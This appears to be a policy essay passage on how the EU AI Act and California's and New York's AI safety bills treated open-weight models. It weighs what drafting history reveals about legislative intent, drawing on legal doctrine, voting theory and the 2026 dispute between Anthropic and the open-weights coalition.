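The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no exemption for open-source models because it had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their use. Someone who published a language model would generally have had duties only if they offered it as part of a regulated system, such as software for screening job applicants.

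ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still working on the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that exempted open-source AI components from most of the law. The exemption expressly excluded foundation models, the Parliament's term for large general-purpose models. Developers of open foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database, just as developers of closed ones would. In July, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other open-source organisations responded with a joint paper asking for lighter, more proportionate rules.

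The governments of France, Germany and Italy wanted to go much further, and in November 2023 they proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties, and that binding rules apply to uses of AI. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, the French company that had published its first open model that September, similarly argued that the Act should regulate products, not the underlying models. Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties for the most powerful models.

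The deal negotiators reached that December contained the partial exemption now in the Act. President Emmanuel Macron criticised the deal within days, warning that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. France accepted the text in February 2024, when the member states approved it unanimously.

The final Act requires much less of most open developers than Parliament's version did, but more than the Commission's proposal, which placed no obligations on someone who only published a general-purpose model. Mistral did not get the exemption it had argued for. Seven months after the deal, it published the weights of Mistral Large 2, which falls outside the Act's exemption for open models because of its research licence and probably also its size.

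### The changes side by side

SB 1047 never took effect, so its final text shows only what the legislature was prepared to enact.

| Clause | Early text | Final text | Effect on open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | Copies the developer controls | Removed a duty that publishers could not meet |
| SB 1047: models covered | Included some below 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Left out cheaper open models |
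| SB 1047: modified copies | Original developer responsible, however much others changed | Responsibility passes at 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million | Small; most modifications use far less |
| SB 1047: standard of care | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger, to qualify for an exemption | "Reasonable care" | Made a careful release easier to defend |
| SB 1047: risky releases | "Refrain from" them | Prohibited | Stricter |
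| SB 1047: oversight | Division with binding guidance | Board and agency regulations | Less risk of rules written only for hosted services |
| SB 1047: main penalties | Possible without harm | Harm or imminent risk needed | No such fine for paperwork alone; injunctions still possible |
| SB 53: smaller models | Covered if the developer also had a very large one | Not covered | Freed most open releases by large companies |
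| SB 53: altered weights | Any unauthorised modification reportable | Only if it causes death or injury | Fewer reports about users' modifications |
| RAISE Act: risky deployment | Prohibited | No prohibition | Removed a possible bar to publication |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | No specific duties | Duties, with a partial open-source exemption below systemic risk | More duties than first proposed, fewer than Parliament wanted |

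## What drafting history can show about intent

The amendments to SB 1047, SB 53 and the AI Act show what legislators changed, but they are much weaker evidence of why they changed it. People arguing about a safety law's "intent" also often mean different things by the word.

### Four things called intent

Intent can mean the motive of the legislator who sponsored a law, the motive of a company that lobbied for it, the purpose written into its text, or the way officials later use it. Evidence that establishes one of these does not by itself establish any of the others.

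Wiener accepted several of the changes to SB 1047 that Anthropic asked for in 2024. He may have agreed with the company's reasons, wanted its support, or thought the changes did no harm. Even if Anthropic had secretly hoped to hurt a competitor, that would not show that Wiener shared the hope. It would be even weaker evidence of what the other legislators intended, since most of them had probably never discussed the clauses with the company.

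Legislators write a bill's statement of purpose for the public and the courts, so a legislator who wanted to cripple open developers probably wouldn't say so there. Legislators with a sincere purpose can also draft a rule badly. The shutdown requirement in an early version of SB 1047 would in effect have banned open releases, but its drafters may only have wanted a way to stop a runaway model.

Officials also use laws for things the legislators who wrote them never imagined. California sued OpenAI under nuisance and unfair-competition laws that are older than language models, so the lawsuit is not evidence of what those legislators thought of AI. Conversely, a legislature could pass a law out of hostility to open weights, and officials might never enforce it.

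### Whether a legislature can intend anything

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle doubted that a legislature has an intent. He wrote that Congress is "a 'they,' not an 'it,'" a phrase quoted in The New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses*. Its members vote for the same bill for different reasons, and there is no clear way to combine those reasons into one intent.

Shepsle drew on the theory of voting, which makes the problem worse than it sounds. In this invented legislature, three groups of equal size are considering an AI safety bill:

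| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety supporters | Bill covering everyone | Bill exempting open models | No bill |
| Open-source supporters | Bill exempting open models | No bill | Bill covering everyone |
| Opponents of regulation | No bill | Bill covering everyone | Bill exempting open models |

The opponents of regulation want no law, but if there has to be one, they want it to treat every company alike. If members first choose between the two bills, the one covering everyone beats the one exempting open developers, then loses to having no law. If they first choose between the exemption bill and no law, the exemption bill wins, then loses to the bill covering everyone. The order of the votes decides whether open developers have duties, even though no member's preferences change. Under the second order, two-thirds of the members prefer the law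 that passes to one with an exemption, but two-thirds would also rather have no law.

Such doubts are common among legal scholars. Manning (2015) reports that textualists, who ask how a reasonable person would read a statute's words, regard the search for legislative intent as a "wild-goose chase". He adds that most rival schools of interpretation start from similar doubts.

The legal philosopher Richard Ekins replies that adding up individual intentions is the wrong approach, because a legislature can act as a group. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse similarly argues that groups like Congress make decisions, and that looking for intent means working out what those decisions meant in context rather than imagining what anyone was thinking.

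On this view, committee reports and rejected amendments are useful because they show what members understood a text to do. When the Assembly committee assured developers that downloaded models would not contain a kill switch, it gave members a public interpretation of the clause before they voted. The European Parliament's 2023 position is even clearer evidence. It expressly excluded open foundation models from the open-source exemption, so Parliament can't have overlooked them.

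But legislators who understand what a clause does may still support it for different reasons. Parliament may have covered open foundation models because it thought them risky, wanted equal treatment, or needed to do so to win a majority. The reasons for a refusal can be similarly unclear. California's legislators did not add to SB 53 the clarification about modified models that business groups wanted. They may have disagreed with it, run out of time or thought the bill was already clear enough.

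### Draft cards and legislative motive

American courts are reluctant to strike down a law because of lawmakers' motives. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse in 1966, a year after Congress made it a crime to knowingly destroy one. He argued that Congress had passed the ban to silence opponents of the Vietnam War.

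His evidence was mainly what three members of Congress had said in a very short debate. The House had passed the bill by 393 votes to 1, and the Supreme Court thought one legislator's reason for making a speech might not be what moved scores of others to vote for the bill. The Court also noted that if it struck down the law because of a bad speech, Congress could pass the same text again after a "wiser" one.

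The Court accepted that judges may consult legislators' statements to interpret an unclear law, and called the committee reports "more authoritative" than the speeches. The reports in O'Brien's case gave some support to both sides, because the committees objected to "defiant" protesters but also worried that destroying draft cards would disrupt the draft.

A developer who challenged SB 53 by quoting a senator's hostile remark about open models would therefore probably lose on that point. Showing the law's inevitable effect would be a better argument. The *O'Brien* opinion explains two older decisions on that ground, one about a tax on newspapers and one about redrawn city boundaries that deprived Black residents of their vote. SB 1047's early shutdown duty could have been challenged on the same ground, whatever its drafters intended.

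The Court does consider motive in a few kinds of cases. One kind involves bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person or an easily identified group without a trial. Judges in these cases may need to decide whether the legislature meant to punish. A law against one named AI laboratory could raise that question, but Kaspersky and Huawei both challenged federal purchasing bans as bills of attainder and lost.

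### Evidence of discriminatory purpose

Motive matters much more in cases of racial discrimination. In *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), a nonprofit wanted to build 190 subsidised homes in a Chicago suburb where only 27 of the 64,000 residents were Black. The village refused to rezone the land. The Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs had to prove the village had a discriminatory purpose, but not that this was its only or main purpose.

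Officials seldom admit to such a purpose, so the Court listed evidence from which a judge may infer it. The list includes the decision's impact, its historical background, the events leading up to it, departures from the usual procedure or criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time.

This test concerns discrimination against people. The Department of Justice's *Title VI Legal Manual* applies it to race, colour and national origin, which are not traits of a downloadable file. Rules against Chinese models come closer, but restricting companies based on their location doesn't necessarily discriminate by ancestry. Although the Court's list would not win the case, it is still a sensible guide to checking whether legislators were hostile to open weights.

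A heavier burden on open developers would be a starting point for showing intent, but the Supreme Court thought impact alone was rarely enough to prove it. One of the exceptions it cited was an 1886 case in which San Francisco refused laundry permits to some 200 Chinese applicants while granting them to nearly all the others. The equivalent here would be an authority that blocked every open model and approved almost every closed one of similar ability, and no authority has such a record.

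The history and timing are more informative. The Court said it would have viewed the case very differently if the village had changed the zoning only after learning of the housing plan. Similarly, a safety bill introduced days after a popular open release would deserve suspicion. Senator Hawley's bill, which followed DeepSeek's R1, fits that description, but it targeted Chinese technology.

A clause on open models that was added overnight without a hearing might be a procedural departure. SB 1047's shutdown duty, by contrast, went through public hearings and became narrower. Both SB 53 and the AI Act mainly use training compute to identify powerful models. If legislators dropped this usual criterion only for open models and covered small ones that posed little risk, that would be a warning sign.

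Statements are the strongest evidence of intent when they come from the people who made the decision. Under the Justice Department's manual, remarks by anyone else are not direct evidence of discrimination. New Jersey's attorney general promised to come after publishers of gun files, but he had no vote in the legislature, so his promise is good evidence of how he planned to enforce the law and weaker evidence of why legislators passed it.

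The manual also quotes a 1979 case, which held that the government must have acted "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. Massachusetts had given veterans preference for state jobs, and over 98% of its veterans were men. Its legislators could easily foresee the effect on women, but the Court was not persuaded that they had wanted it. The AI Act's preamble likewise shows that lawmakers knew compliance might be harder after an open release, but not that they hoped this would discourage publication.

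Even if the plaintiffs in *Arlington Heights* had proved a bad motive, the village could still have won by showing that it would have made the same decision without it. Much of SB 53 would probably pass that test, because legislators had reasons to want safety frameworks and incident reports from closed developers too.

### How much an exemption proves

Some arithmetic suggests that a late exemption for open models is weaker evidence of intent than either supporters or critics of a safety law claim. Supporters sometimes cite such an exemption as proof of good faith, while critics cite it as proof that the original draft was hostile.

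Suppose the drafters either were careless about open models or were hostile to them but needed votes. All the figures here are invented. Careless drafters add an exemption after protests with probability 0.7, because they never meant to cause the problem. Hostile drafters do so with probability 0.5, because they sometimes have to give way. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the exemption favours carelessness over hostility, is:

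0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would move from 50% to about 58% for carelessness. Someone who started at 25% would move to about 32%, so neither has much reason to change their view.

A refusal to add the exemption would be slightly more informative. Careless drafters would refuse with probability 0.3 and hostile ones with probability 0.5, so the likelihood ratio is 0.6, and the person who started out 50% confident that the drafters were careless would drop to about 38%.

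Four independent exemptions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.4, would have a combined ratio of about 3.8, which would raise a probability of 50% to 79%. But legislators often agree to several changes in one bargain, and four exemptions from the same deal may be little better as evidence than one.

An internal memo about stopping open releases would be much stronger evidence of intent. If hostile drafters left such a memo 20% of the time and careless ones 1% of the time, finding one would favour hostility by 20 to 1. Not finding one would favour carelessness by only about 1.24 to 1 (0.99 / 0.8), because most hostile drafters would not have left one either.

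The example also leaves out drafters who were neither careless nor hostile. They may have covered open models deliberately because they thought the risk justified it, then accepted an exemption when someone showed them that a duty was impossible to meet. Even with good figures, a choice between only carelessness and hostility would misdescribe them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Mixed motives can also help a law pass. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, gives the example of American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because people who couldn't buy a legal drink on Sunday might buy an illegal one. As a government economist, Yandle had noticed that companies did not always oppose costly regulations and sometimes feared losing them.

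Yandle returned to the theory in 1999 with *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, which explains that the details of a rule usually show who profits. Bootleggers, for example, wanted Sunday sales banned but not Sunday drinking. His best modern example is a 1977 law that required new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal, to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Environmental groups welcomed the rule, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner western coal.

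Yandle's theory explains how a coalition can succeed, but it does not show that a rule is bad or that its moral supporters are insincere. A company can also belong to both of the theory's camps, because the same executive can fear a technology and profit from a rule against it.

For open weights, evidence for the theory would be details in a law that help closed developers without making anyone safer. Examples would be a ban based on a model's licence, or a costly test for new models that exempts equally capable ones already on sale. A rule that covered only powerful models, open or closed, would fit the theory less well.

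### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

Both halves of Yandle's theory appeared in the July 2026 argument over open weights. US officials were reportedly considering measures against Chinese models, and Kimi K3 had just alarmed Silicon Valley. On 24 July, Nvidia published its open letter with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation.

The signatories argued that open models widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on one supplier. They also thought openness could improve safety, because attackers will use advanced AI and defenders need similarly capable models. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for shared computing power and research tools.

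That coalition also had both principled and commercial motives. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have promoted open software for decades. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, regardless of who trained them, and cheap models bring it more customers. These motives don't make the letter's arguments right or wrong.

Anthropic did not sign. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Google and OpenAI also held off at first but joined over the following weekend. That left Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, and David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to protect its business.

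Anthropic published a reply by Amodei, its chief executive, on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He admitted that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal.

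Amodei instead supported tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wanted the tests to take place before release and cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment. He also rejected the letter's claim that openness necessarily helps defenders. He feared that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a biological weapon, while a defence could take years to deliver.

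By Yandle's standard, the reply is mixed evidence. Anthropic rejected a ban, which would have been the obvious bootlegger's rule. But a company gives up little by rejecting an unpopular ban, and the measures on chips and distillation would slow cheaper Chinese competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), also finds the complaint about distillation awkward coming from an industry that has faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books.

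### Whether equal testing is equal

Critics of Anthropic's proposal reply that one test for everyone would still favour large closed developers, partly because smaller ones would spend a larger share of their revenue on it. If testing a model cost $5 million, an invented figure, a laboratory with revenue of $50 million would spend 10% of it on one test. Anthropic, whose revenue was reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August, would spend less than 0.01%.

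An open model is also more likely to fail testing than an equally capable closed one, because testers must assume that users will remove its safeguards. Sacks added that a testing agency would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. He called such an agency a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers.

Amodei answers the cost argument by proposing to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that Amodei went further in August, saying Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Mishcon de Reya considers a capability threshold with exemptions for small developers "the right structure", but does not want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone.

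That answer works for a university group with a modest model, but it leaves open how to treat a small company with a very capable one. An exemption based on revenue could let a dangerous model go untested because its developer has little revenue. Basing the exemption on capability instead would make the small company pay for testing, unless the government or an independent body covered the cost.

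As with SB 53's risk assessments, a worse result for an open model may reflect a real difference in risk. Amodei wants tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, and he mentions training methods that might make open models safer. He does not specify in his post what should happen to a model that fails, and much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics depends on this. If developers only had to publish the result, they could still release the weights. If they could not release a model that failed, the policy would amount to a ban on those open models, though not on open models as a category.

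Amodei's post is good evidence that Anthropic's stated policy is testing, not a ban, so anyone who attributes a ban to the company needs evidence that it lobbied for one. The post cannot prove his motive, because a sincere executive and a calculating one could have published the same words. Internal documents and the company's behaviour when a proposed threshold hurt its own products but spared an open competitor's would be better evidence. The same caution applies to Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models and signed the letter after initially staying out.
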